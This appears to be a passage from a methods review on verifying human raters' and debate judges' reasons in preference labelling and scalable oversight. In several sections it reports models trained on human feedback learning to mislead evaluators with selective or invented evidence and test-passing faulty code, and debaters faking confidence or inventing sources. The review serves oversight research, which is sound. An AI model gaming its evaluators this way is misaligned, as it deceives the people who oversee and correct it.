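A record of what a rater read can contradict the reason they gave for preferring one response in a particular pair. The most detailed such record for preference labels is PreferRead, a mouse-tracking dataset from de Langis and colleagues, in which raters uncovered blurred text as they read. Its 1,000 pairs came from the "helpful" part of a public Anthropic dataset, and 300 people each judged ten of them, so every pair had three raters. A request and its two responses together averaged 356 words. After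 each choice, the rater picked a reason from five options: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they ended up choosing in 38.4% of trials, to the rejected response in 25.4% and to the request in 26.1%. Among raters who re-read anything, 74.0% returned to their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check. In about 18% of trials, raters went back and forth between the two responses.

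Raters were most likely to skip the later parts of a response when it was the one they rejected. De Langis and colleagues infer that raters often decide partway through. That is plausible, but the record can't show whether a rater stopped because they had decided, or lost interest and then chose the response they had read more of. Putting the same factual error in the first sentence for some raters and in the last for others would show how much the skipping matters. The researchers found no sign that raters who read less agreed less with others, but all three raters of a pair could miss the same error at the end and still agree.

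Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. If the two options were about equally popular, that means two raters agreed around 62% of the time. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Raters who agreed re-read more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Some of this is probably due to the pairs rather than the raters, since a close call would slow people down and divide them.

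The researchers also tested whether raters who gave the same reason were more likely to agree, and found a link just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). This may overstate the evidence, because the reported test has four degrees of freedom. That fits a comparison of agreement rates across the five reasons, whereas a comparison of raters who shared a reason with raters who didn't would have one degree of freedom. The list of reasons was also crude, because the task was to choose the more helpful response and the first option was "More Helpful".

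With blurred text, a record that the rater never uncovered a sentence is close to conclusive evidence that they didn't check it. With ordinary scrolling, the researcher can reject a rater's claim to have checked a sentence only if it never appeared on the screen. The researcher should check the raw record for whole sentences, because a single missing word doesn't prove that the rater skipped it. De Langis and colleagues dropped pauses on a word of less than 160 milliseconds or more than 4 seconds, and by that measure the average rater covered only 55% of the words in the responses. Some reasons don't require complete reading, since a rater can fairly call a response too wordy after reading half of it.

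A record of what raters read cannot confirm their stated reasons. The doctors' reports matched what they had looked at but not their decisions, so agreement with the reading record is only weak evidence for a stated reason.

### Finding features that nobody thought to test

Crossed pairs test only the features that the researcher thought to vary. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searches existing preference data for other features. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with about four of 32 recurring features. An AI model reads examples of each feature and names it, for instance "uses emojis", and the researchers keep only names that correctly predict where the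 feature occurs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant. This last step is the basic test, applied to features that the method found instead of ones that the researcher chose.

The researchers applied it to seven datasets. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between AI models, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, a dataset of AI-written responses meant to express diverse values, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The raters may have been marking down off-topic responses rather than showing hostility to environmental concerns.

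Some raters in Community Alignment had also written explanations of their choices, which the method never used. An AI judge compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features present in each pair of responses and matched 60.4% to at least one feature, compared with 33.3% for features that were absent. This is good evidence that raters describe differences that exist between the responses, but much weaker evidence about whether those differences decided the choice.

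The method is also poorly suited to detecting differences in substance. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, and Movva and colleagues removed as many questions with objectively right answers, such as math problems, as they could. The two Everest responses, one with 70 °C and the other with 85 °C, would have almost identical embeddings. The embeddings also don't include the request, so the method can't distinguish a list the user asked for from one the user didn't. The researchers acknowledge that the features correlate with choices but aren't proven to cause them.

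An older method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), derives written principles that could explain the choices in a dataset and has AI annotators test them. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Either method can supply a shortlist of features to test in an experiment. If a feature that nobody mentioned in interviews strongly predicts choices, the researcher can build crossed pairs around it and ask about it at the end of the next round of interviews.

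### The same words, read and heard

To study length without editing the text, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared ratings of the same responses in text and speech in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They used a synthetic voice to make spoken versions of 100 pairs of responses from PRISM. About half of their 94 participants read the responses and the others listened, and everyone rated them from 1 to 100.

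Readers and listeners both gave longer responses higher ratings, but one standard deviation more length went with 4.92 more points from readers and only 3.52 more from listeners. If length helped only by adding information, the two effects should have been about equal, because both groups got the same information. Some of the effect on readers may therefore come from seeing a long block of text.

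The difference between the groups could have other explanations. Listeners had to play each response to the end before they could replay it, so they couldn't skip the final third as a reader can. Long recordings also took more of their time, which some may have resented. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and listeners still favored longer responses. The result supports the idea that the look of the text contributes to the effect, but it doesn't show that substance explains the rest.

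Readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. The study had no second group of readers, so it's unclear how often two groups would agree when both read the text. In their explanations, readers used the words "detail" and "response" more often, while listeners more often used "user" and "help". Readers also rewarded length more, which is consistent with their more frequent mentions of detail. Comparing groups like this could show that stated reasons contain some information about surface influences even when no individual rater admits to any.

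### Reading the three kinds of evidence together

A researcher may have a rater's stated reason, a record of what the rater read and a set of fitted weights. The reason and the record can concern a single pair of responses, while the weights describe a tendency over many pairs. A rater with a large weight on length may therefore still have chosen on accuracy in a particular pair. Conclusions about an individual rater also need weights fitted to that rater's own choices, not the group's. In the table, "read" means that the rater uncovered or displayed the passages where the two responses differ.

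| Stated reason | Reading record | Fitted weights | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Read | Accuracy large, length near zero | The reason describes the rater's usual basis for choosing. Other reasons from this rater on similar pairs deserve some trust. |
| Accuracy | Read | Both clearly above zero | The reason is incomplete. Supply verified answers and refit, to see whether length was standing in for accuracy. |
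| Accuracy | Read | Length large, accuracy near zero | The rater may be unable to spot the errors, or may be reciting the guidelines. Test whether they can identify the right answer when asked directly. |
| Accuracy | Did not read | Length large, accuracy near zero | Reject the claim to have compared the passages. Length is the likelier basis for the choice. |
| Accuracy | Did not read | Accuracy large, length near zero | The rater usually judges accuracy but did not check these passages. Look for another clue in the text or a fault in the recording. |
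| Length or detail | Read | Length large, accuracy near zero | The report fits the choices. Find out whether the rater thinks the task asks for detail, and clarify the instructions if it doesn't. |
| Length or detail | Read | Accuracy large, length near zero | "Detail" may mean correct and specific content. Ask the rater to point to an example. |
| Any | Any | Too imprecise to separate from zero | The weights neither support nor contradict the reason. Collect more crossed pairs, or report results only for the group. |

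## Judges in debates and AI-assisted oversight studies

Checking raters' stated reasons against their choices works best when raters have some chance of telling which response is better. Most have little chance when the responses are specialist medical answers or programs of several thousand lines. Researchers use scalable oversight to try to help raters judge such responses, usually with assistance from other AI models.

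In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides which side won. One model might argue that water boils at 70 °C on the summit of Everest, and the other that it boils at 85 °C. The judge can decide without knowing physics if each model exposes the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hypothesizing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training models to win debates also trains them to be honest. With rater assistance, only one model answers, and a second model checks the answer and gives the rater a report of possible errors.

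A judge's verdict records no more about the judge's thinking than a preference label does, and some correct verdicts will be lucky. Suppose judges choosing between two answers either work out the right one or guess. Half the guesses are right, so there is one lucky correct verdict for every wrong one. At 80% accuracy, a quarter of the correct verdicts are lucky, and at 60%, two-thirds are. The true share may be lower, because misleading arguments also cause some wrong verdicts, and those have no lucky counterpart. Judges can also be right for a bad reason, such as following the more confident debater when that debater happens to be honest. Training on their verdicts then rewards confidence, even though the debater defending the wrong answer may be the more confident one in the next debate.

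### The case for studying judges

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that whether debate works depends on facts about people that only experiments can establish. They expected debate to help a judge who can follow an argument and check facts reach answers they couldn't have found alone, but expected a judge with a strong bias to reward debaters for appealing to it. They suspected that a threshold of ability separated these outcomes, and didn't know which side of it most people were on.

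AI models of the time couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using human debaters. Social scientists could then find out how to recognise good judges, whether training helps, and whether someone who judges well in one subject also judges well in another.

One of their own informal trials shows why a verdict isn't enough. Two people, one honest and one lying, debated whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The judge, a layperson, picked the liar because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected this simple mistake. From the verdict alone, it would have looked as if the liar had argued better. In a second debate, the judge was allowed to ask questions throughout.

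They also warned that honest people may win for reasons that would not apply to AI debaters. A human liar may hesitate or sound nervous. In a game where two people argued about a picture that the judge couldn't see, the judge could have caught the liar by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A judge who says "he took too long to answer" may have a good reason for distrusting a person, but that reason doesn't help much in predicting how the same judge would do with AI debaters.

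### What human debate studies recorded

The first results, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, were discouraging. People who knew a long text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Reading these arguments did not make other people, acting as judges, more accurate, though reading passages that someone had selected from the text did. A follow-up that added a round of counter-arguments also found no benefit. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the judges ignored the arguments or the honest and dishonest ones cancelled out.

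*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit with longer, interactive debates. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, but they could show the judge short quotations. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The team introduced consultancy only partway through data collection, so the comparison is less clean than a randomised one.

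This study also recorded the most about how judges reached their verdicts. On each turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could write questions or explain how they saw the debate so far. A scoring rule encouraged honest probabilities:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who continued twice scores −0.42 if they end with 80% on the correct answer, or −2.42 if they end with 80% on the wrong one. Judges who overstate their confidence therefore lower their expected score. The judges competed for a place on a leaderboard, but their scores did not affect their pay.

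Afterwards, everyone filled in a feedback form, which helped the researchers work out why judges got some debates wrong. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. These findings are useful and could not have come from accuracy alone, but they cover only mistakes, so they don't show how many correct verdicts rested on bad reasons. Participants also saw the correct answer before they filled in the form, so judges who had been wrong had more reason than the others to examine how they had reached their verdict.

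In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models, again using stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without any help. *Can we trust the judge*, an untested proposal posted on a forum, says that this study and the one by Michael and colleagues recorded judges' decisions only as right or wrong. This is unfair to Michael and colleagues, who recorded probabilities on every turn, though people do usually quote the right-or-wrong results.

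In these studies, judges had almost no information beyond the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether specific claims were true. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim or one copy acted as a consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

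The consultancy results show why judges' reasons could matter. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it, while judges who started out right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. The judges may have been able to tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, or those who started out wrong may just have been less sure of themselves.

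Rahman and colleagues had the material to look into this, because judges wrote a justification for their final verdict in each of the 896 sessions. However, the paper's main analysis of persuasion covers the AI models' arguments rather than these justifications. GPT-4o and a second AI model classified the strategies in the arguments and found that debaters relied mostly on presenting conflicting evidence. This doesn't show which strategies persuaded the judges.

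The most recent large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected no written reasons. It asked people about scientific and technical developments that few non-experts know well, such as mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements and gave their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 38 were right before the debate (41.3%) and 53 afterwards (57.6%). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, so the main group's 16-point gain may be unusually high.

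After a consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The procedure asked for choices and confidence but no explanation, so the data can't show what in the consultant's messages reassured people.

One part of the experiment came close to testing reasons in another way. After the debate, 89 people answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Someone who learns from a debate that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and infers that such aircraft existed, should do better on a question about a later crash. Of the 89 people, 58.4% answered correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this figure is close to the main group's. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so it is also compatible with guessing. A larger version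 of this test would be valuable because judges who were right about the first claim by luck would have no advantage on the related question.

### Raters with an AI assistant

In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) of Google DeepMind described giving raters an AI fact-checker that searches for evidence and writes a report. The team compares raters' accuracy with and without the report. Bridgers gave no results but explained why an overall improvement in accuracy can be misleading. In an invented example, the fact-checker is right about 80 of 100 responses.

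| | Rater alone | Rater with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right (80 responses) | 70% correct | 90% correct |
| Assistant is wrong (20 responses) | 70% correct | 40% correct |
| All 100 responses | 70% correct | 80% correct |

The assistant improves overall accuracy by 10 points. But when it is wrong, it makes raters much less accurate than they would have been alone, which Bridgers calls over-trust. When it is right, raters reject its advice 10% of the time, which is a sign of under-trust.

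The 90% in the top row also mixes two kinds of rater. Some checked the evidence and agreed with it, while others copied the assistant's conclusion. A researcher can separate them by asking raters to point to the evidence that settled the question and recording whether they opened it. Planting errors in a few reports serves the same purpose as crossed pairs, because raters who copy will accept the errors.

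Study software can record decisions that no reviewer made. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants, some of whom had an AI assistant, had ten minutes to check whether a court case met a list of requirements. When the time ran out, the website marked any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied. A "satisfied" mark could therefore mean that a participant had checked the requirement or had never looked at it. Researchers should remove the marks the website filled in before interviewing anyone about their decisions.

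### When tone is fair evidence

Judges who can't assess the substance may still notice that one side keeps contradicting itself, and it seems reasonable for them to take that into account. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that non-experts can judge whether to trust an expert from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models.

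Tone is still a surface feature, since the task doesn't ask about it, but it can carry information about substance. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and that 80% of correct answers sound confident compared with 40% of wrong ones. The chance that a confident answer is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.67$$

A judge with no other information is right to prefer the confident answer. But if developers train the model on this judge's verdicts, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is correct, because sounding confident is easy. Once 80% of wrong answers sound confident too, the probability that the confident answer is correct falls to 0.5, so confidence no longer helps the judge choose. The judge can't notice this change and keeps trusting confident answers.

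In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary training can have a similar effect. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the models became better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming problems. Although nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, they learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators ran.

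Interviews with those evaluators could show which of their habits the models had exploited. One evaluator may have accepted a faulty program because it passed three sensible tests, and would need better tests. Another may have accepted one because the code was hard to read and time was short, and would need more time. On the reading questions, an interviewer could ask the evaluator to find the quotation that convinced them. If the quotation isn't in the passage, software that checks quotations would help more than advice to read carefully. Interviews about correct answers that evaluators accepted would be just as useful, because they may have relied on the same habits there.

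Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training AI systems that do research for human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. By this argument, any clue that judges rely on will become less reliable as training continues, unless it is hard to fake.

Consistency should remain a useful clue for judges longer than tone, because a false story is difficult to maintain against an opponent looking for contradictions. But it can still fail: Carro and colleagues told both of their debaters to keep to a coherent line of reasoning, which would have left judges with fewer contradictions to catch. Michael and colleagues removed writing time as a clue. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they held back each pair of speeches until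 both were ready.

When a judge cites a clue like this, the researcher should record it separately from reasons of substance and from simple liking. "I couldn't check the chemistry, but B changed its figure twice" is a better reason than "B was easier to read". The researcher should then check whether B did change its figure, and whether answers with changing figures are more often wrong. The second check should use responses from the current model that experts have already marked as correct or incorrect, and it needs repeating after each round of training.

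### Interviewing a judge turn by turn

Debates have an advantage over ordinary comparisons because the judge's opinion develops in stages that a researcher can record. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, propose storing every speech, the evidence cited in it, and the judge's verdict and reasons as linked records, so that analysts can trace a reason back to a particular statement. Linked records make it possible to check a justification, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues go too far in saying that the verdict and justification together reveal how the judge decided, given how readily Wu's participants justified responses they had rejected.

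Before the debate, the interviewer asks the judge to restate the question, which would have caught the misunderstanding about P and BPP. The judge then gives a starting confidence and updates it after each round. When the confidence changes, the interviewer asks neutrally whether anything in that round made a difference and, if so, what. The judge points to a statement in the transcript or names something else, such as the tone.

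A judge who expects these questions may start looking for statements to point to. The researcher can measure this effect by randomly assigning some judges to be questioned only after the verdict, with the record of their confidence in front of them, and comparing the two groups' accuracy. Judges should answer all the questions before they learn which side was right.

Experts who haven't seen the judge's answers then mark each statement as true or false, and as relevant or irrelevant to the question. AISI's agenda describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. If the experts can't decide whether a statement is true, the interviewer should have asked what the judge took it to mean.

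In the following invented debate about Everest, the judge starts at 50%.

| Round | Main argument for 70 °C | Main argument for 85 °C | Confidence in 70 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air pressure at the summit is a third of that at sea level | Climbers cook with boiling water at high camps | 55% |
| 2 | The boiling point falls about 1 °C for every 300 metres, and the summit is at 8,849 metres | That rule works only on low hills | 60% |
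| 3 | Every mountaineering manual gives 70 °C | The manuals copy one another | 85% |

The judge correctly chooses 70 °C. When asked about the jump in round 3, the judge cites the manuals and adds that the other side "didn't even deny it". The experts find that the debater made up the claim about the manuals, most of which give no figure. When asked about round 2, the judge says, "I wasn't going to start doing sums", but the calculation gives about 70 °C and nearly settles the question.

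An accuracy score would count this as a success for debate. In training, the verdict would reward everything the winning model wrote, including the invented manuals, and the model could use the same trick when arguing for a wrong answer. The interview suggests giving judges a way to check claims about sources and requiring debaters to write out their calculations in full.

The judge may still be wrong about what caused the jump. The judge may have only absorbed the earlier arguments by round 3, or the weak reply may have mattered more than the claim about the manuals. Testing the cause requires new judges, because one judge can't read the same debate afresh. Some would read the original, others a version without the manuals, and a third group a version in which the 85 °C side claims the manuals instead. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project that builds on the blueprint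 by Liu and colleagues, uses this last kind of change, moving the same advantage from one side to the other to see whether the winner changes. If removing the manuals cut the share of judges choosing 70 °C from 75% to 55%, a researcher would need about 90 judges per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

With many statements per judge, researchers can also measure how well someone tells true claims from false ones, whatever their verdicts. *Can we trust the judge* suggests having judges rate the truth of each claim in a debate and then calculating a standard measure of sensitivity:

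$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of false claims they accept, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a $d'$ of about 1.1, as does a judge who accepts 90% and 58%. They are about equally good at telling true from false, but the second is more inclined to accept any claim, so a debater who invents sources will do better with that judge. Rating every claim is slow and probably makes people read more critically than usual, so it is better suited to selecting and training judges than to finding out how they normally decide.

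## What the checks cost and how they can be scaled

An hour-long interview might cover four pairs of responses, and a developer may have 100,000 labels. The developer can't check every label this way, so they need to know which costs grow with the number of labels and which problems each check can find.

### Three levels of checking

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of checking and price each as a percentage added to the cost of labelling.

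| Level | Stated extra cost | What researchers add | What they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 5–10% | Repeats of 5–8% of each rater's items | Unreliable raters, and ratings with no preference behind them |
| Targeted | 15–25% | Repeats, plus rewordings of 10–15% of items | Also judgments that change with the wording, and the items that cause this |
| Research-grade | 50% or more | Retests of 20–30% of items after one to two weeks, rewordings shown to the same rater, comparisons between groups of raters, interviews with 10 to 20 raters | Also criteria that raters interpret in different ways |

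Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a job of 10,000 items at $0.50 each, shared among five raters. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget and gives each rater 100 repeats. They say that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough for a reliable estimate, but that seems too few for choices between two responses. If a rater makes the same choice in 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency runs from 48% to 85%, so they could be choosing at random. With 70 out of 100, it runs from 60% to 78%.

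They put targeted checking at 15–25%, but it comes to only 7–10% in their example. The example includes the $250 of repeats, an optional $100 for raters who judge both wordings, and two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 rewordings, or 7 to 14 seconds each. The writer has to change the wording without changing the question, which is easy to get wrong. Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second criterion and spoils the comparison. At one minute per rewording and $60 an hour, the writing would cost $1,000, and the total would be 25% even without the optional labels. The higher estimate is probably the realistic one.

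Interviews are included only at the research-grade level, which Ghafouri and colleagues say roughly doubles the cost of labelling. The two cheaper levels test only consistency, so a developer who stops there may never find out that raters misread the criterion. But a developer can run the interviews without adopting the rest of the research-grade level.

### A budget for interviews

Suppose each interview costs $30 for the rater and four hours of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, to prepare, hold the interview, listen to the recording again and code it. At these assumed rates, 15 interviews cost

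$$15 \times (\$30 + 4 \times \$60) = \$4{,}050$$

This is 81% of the $5,000 job above. It is 0.8% of a $500,000 contract, which Lambert describes as a smaller one.

The cost of the interviews does not depend on the number of labels, because interviews test how people understand and carry out a task, and the task is the same however many labels they produce. Raters who misread "helpful" in the first thousand pairs will misread it in the next hundred thousand. The developer needs new interviews when it rewrites the guidelines, moves to a different kind of response or hires a different kind of rater. A developer with separate guidelines for coding and general chat, and with both crowdworkers and professionals labelling each, has four combinations to check. At 15 interviews per combination, the checks cost $16,200.

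For the $5,000 job, five interviews at $1,350 may be the most that is reasonable, but they will miss many of the less common misreadings. It would be better to reuse what interviewers learned on an earlier job with the same guidelines and similar raters.

Each interview costs $270, of which $240 pays for the researcher's time. Most ways of cutting the cost therefore replace the researcher, either in asking the questions or in analysing the answers.

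### Questions inside the labelling task

The simplest substitute for an interviewer is a text box. In web probing, researchers follow a question in an online survey with an open one, such as "What does the term 'civil disobedience' mean to you?" *Web probing* (Behr, Meitinger and colleagues, 2017) traces these follow-up questions to cognitive interviewing.

Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, tested the same four survey questions in cognitive interviews and in an online questionnaire. They paid 20 people €30 each for an hour-long interview, and 508 people €5 each for a 25-minute questionnaire that also contained other studies. The two methods revealed nearly the same problems and led to identical rewordings of all four questions. However, the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers, so their reading of one set may have influenced their reading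 of the other.

The methods gave different estimates of how common the problems were. In the interviews, 30% of people (six of 20) said that "civil disobedience" was unfamiliar, compared with 5% online. Lenzner and Neuert suggest that people in an interview often comment on a question without being asked, while people online answer only the question in the box. The interview figure also comes from a small sample.

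About 14% of the time, online respondents skipped the follow-up question, wrote something too short or unclear to use, or copied a definition from the web. Today some would paste in a chatbot's answer, which would be no more useful and harder to spot.

The misreadings also pushed people's answers in one direction. Those who associated civil disobedience with violence were more likely to rate the right to it as unimportant. A larger sample doesn't cancel out this kind of error, including when raters misread "helpful".

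Behr (2012) found that people gave more meaningful answers when the page showed the original question and their answer. The more follow-up questions they had already seen, the less likely they were to answer another. A labelling site could therefore keep both responses on screen and ask about meaning after perhaps one pair in fifty.

Typing answers is a burden. According to *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, written answers are shorter than spoken ones and much more often missing or impossible to interpret. Large samples also take more work to analyse, according to slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023). One remedy is to use closed questions. In *Open-ended versus Closed Probes*, Neuert, Meitinger and Behr (2023) describe a format whose answer options come from earlier interviews, so researchers still have to do some interviews first.

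Even open answers cost little to collect and code. If 300 raters each spend a minute on one question at $25 an hour, their answers cost $125. About 258 of the answers would be usable at Lenzner and Neuert's rate, and coding them at a minute each would cost another $258. The total of $383 is less than the price of two interviews.

The text box offers no way to follow up on a vague answer, but the site can show raters a new pair of responses, like those interviewers use to find out what a rater means by "helpful". Raters can compare the pair without typing.

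### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Anthropic (2025) used its Claude model to interview 1,250 people for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they use AI at work. Human researchers reviewed the planned questions and helped with the analysis. Of the participants, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. These ratings are good evidence that people will accept an AI interviewer, but they don't measure whether the answers were accurate.

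Anthropic's results hint that people may misdescribe how they use AI. In the interviews, 65% of people said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. When Anthropic had earlier classified real conversations with Claude, it found that only 47% of tasks were collaborative. The two figures come from different people and measure different things, and Anthropic lists several explanations for the gap that don't involve misreporting. But if people do misdescribe what they do, interviewing more of them won't correct the error.

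Few studies have compared AI interviewers with human ones. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) report an experiment in which 41 university students had a text-chat interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small AI model running on a local computer. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, reports that answers were equally relevant in both groups, with an average score of 4.9, and slightly less specific with the AI (3.5 compared with 3.8). The difference in specificity was not statistically significant, but with about 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. The AI interviews produced more text overall because the AI wrote its questions faster.

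Much larger tests are now under way. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) used five AI interviewers to repeat three published studies with 450 people. The topics were weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI in office work. People may have thought about these topics for years, but a rater has to describe a choice made a few minutes ago, which probably requires more careful questioning.

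*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommended them for interviews where follow-up questions aren't central. That would exclude most cognitive interviewing, though models have improved a good deal since. The review also suggested them for sensitive topics, where people may adjust their answers to please a human. Raters might admit more readily to an AI that they skim, unless they think their employer will read the transcript. A text-only interviewer can't hear hesitation, which Conrad and Blair taught their interviewers to follow up.

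A developer could test an AI interviewer by deliberately giving raters different definitions of the same word and checking whether the interviewer can identify them. For example, 20 raters could receive guidelines that define "helpful" as comforting, and another 20 could receive guidelines that define it as informative. The AI would interview half of each group and experienced human interviewers would interview the rest, with neither told which guidelines a rater received. The developer would then count how often each kind of interviewer correctly identified a rater's definition.

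### Automatic transcription and coding

Software can also do the analysis. Byrd and colleagues blamed their small samples on the work of listening to and coding think-aloud recordings. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps for 640 people who thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. One AI model transcribed the recordings, and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a map of the calculations the player had tried.

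Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours and cost about $49,000 at $60 an hour. The model coded them in under two hours for $74.

The model's maps differed from the human coders' maps more than the coders' maps differed from each other, though many of its disagreements were no larger than theirs. The model also had help from software that could check every step for impossible arithmetic and send the mistakes back for correction. A model coding raters' remarks would lack this help, because software can't check in the same way whether "this one really goes into it" refers to a response's length or its content. The results for arithmetic therefore don't show how well a model would code talk about preferences.

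When speech was collected remotely, 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the website prompted people who fell silent. Thinking aloud may also have lowered performance slightly. People who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, compared with 53% for a control group of 60 people who worked normally, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

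For preference labels, two people and the model should first code the same sample of segments. If the model agrees with each person on surface remarks about as well as the two people agree with each other, it can code the remaining segments. A person should still read the segments that come just before each choice, because those few remarks matter most and are often the vaguest.

### Reasons that a model reconstructs

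Some researchers have a model infer a rater's reasoning from the label instead of asking the rater. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model the rating instructions and an item that people had already rated, such as a short story or a chatbot's answer. The model generated 16 lines of reasoning, each ending in a rating, and the researchers kept only the first whose rating matched the human one.

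This reasoning can help improve AI judges. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on it, the average rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave a correlation of 0.191. They also used the reasoning to write clearer rating instructions, which raised the average correlation for four leading models from 0.316 to 0.361.

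None of this shows that the raters reasoned the same way. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test this, yet they conclude that the reconstructed reasoning is a "high-fidelity" stand-in for that of human judges. The filter is too weak to support that conclusion, because a model guessing at random on a five-point scale has a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 tries. In most of the datasets, the human rating was also a consensus of several raters, so there was no single line of reasoning to recover.

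Reconstructed reasons, like the explanations that Just and colleagues had a model write, are not evidence of why the rater preferred one response, and they should not appear in a dataset as if raters had given them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest showing raters several reconstructed explanations and letting them pick the one closest to their own, which would be quicker than asking them to write one. But raters who can defend a response they rejected could surely also accept a well-written explanation that wasn't their reason. The list would need some unflattering options, such as "I preferred the layout", and occasionally an explanation that fits neither response, to catch raters who pick anything plausible.

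### Whether AI judges' explanations could replace raters'

AI judges already supply many preference labels, and developers can prompt them to explain each one. Even when an AI judge agrees with a rater, its explanation covers only its own verdict and doesn't show why the rater chose that response. The AI's explanation could replace the rater's only where the AI judge also replaces the rater, and the developer then needs to know whether the AI's explanations can be trusted.

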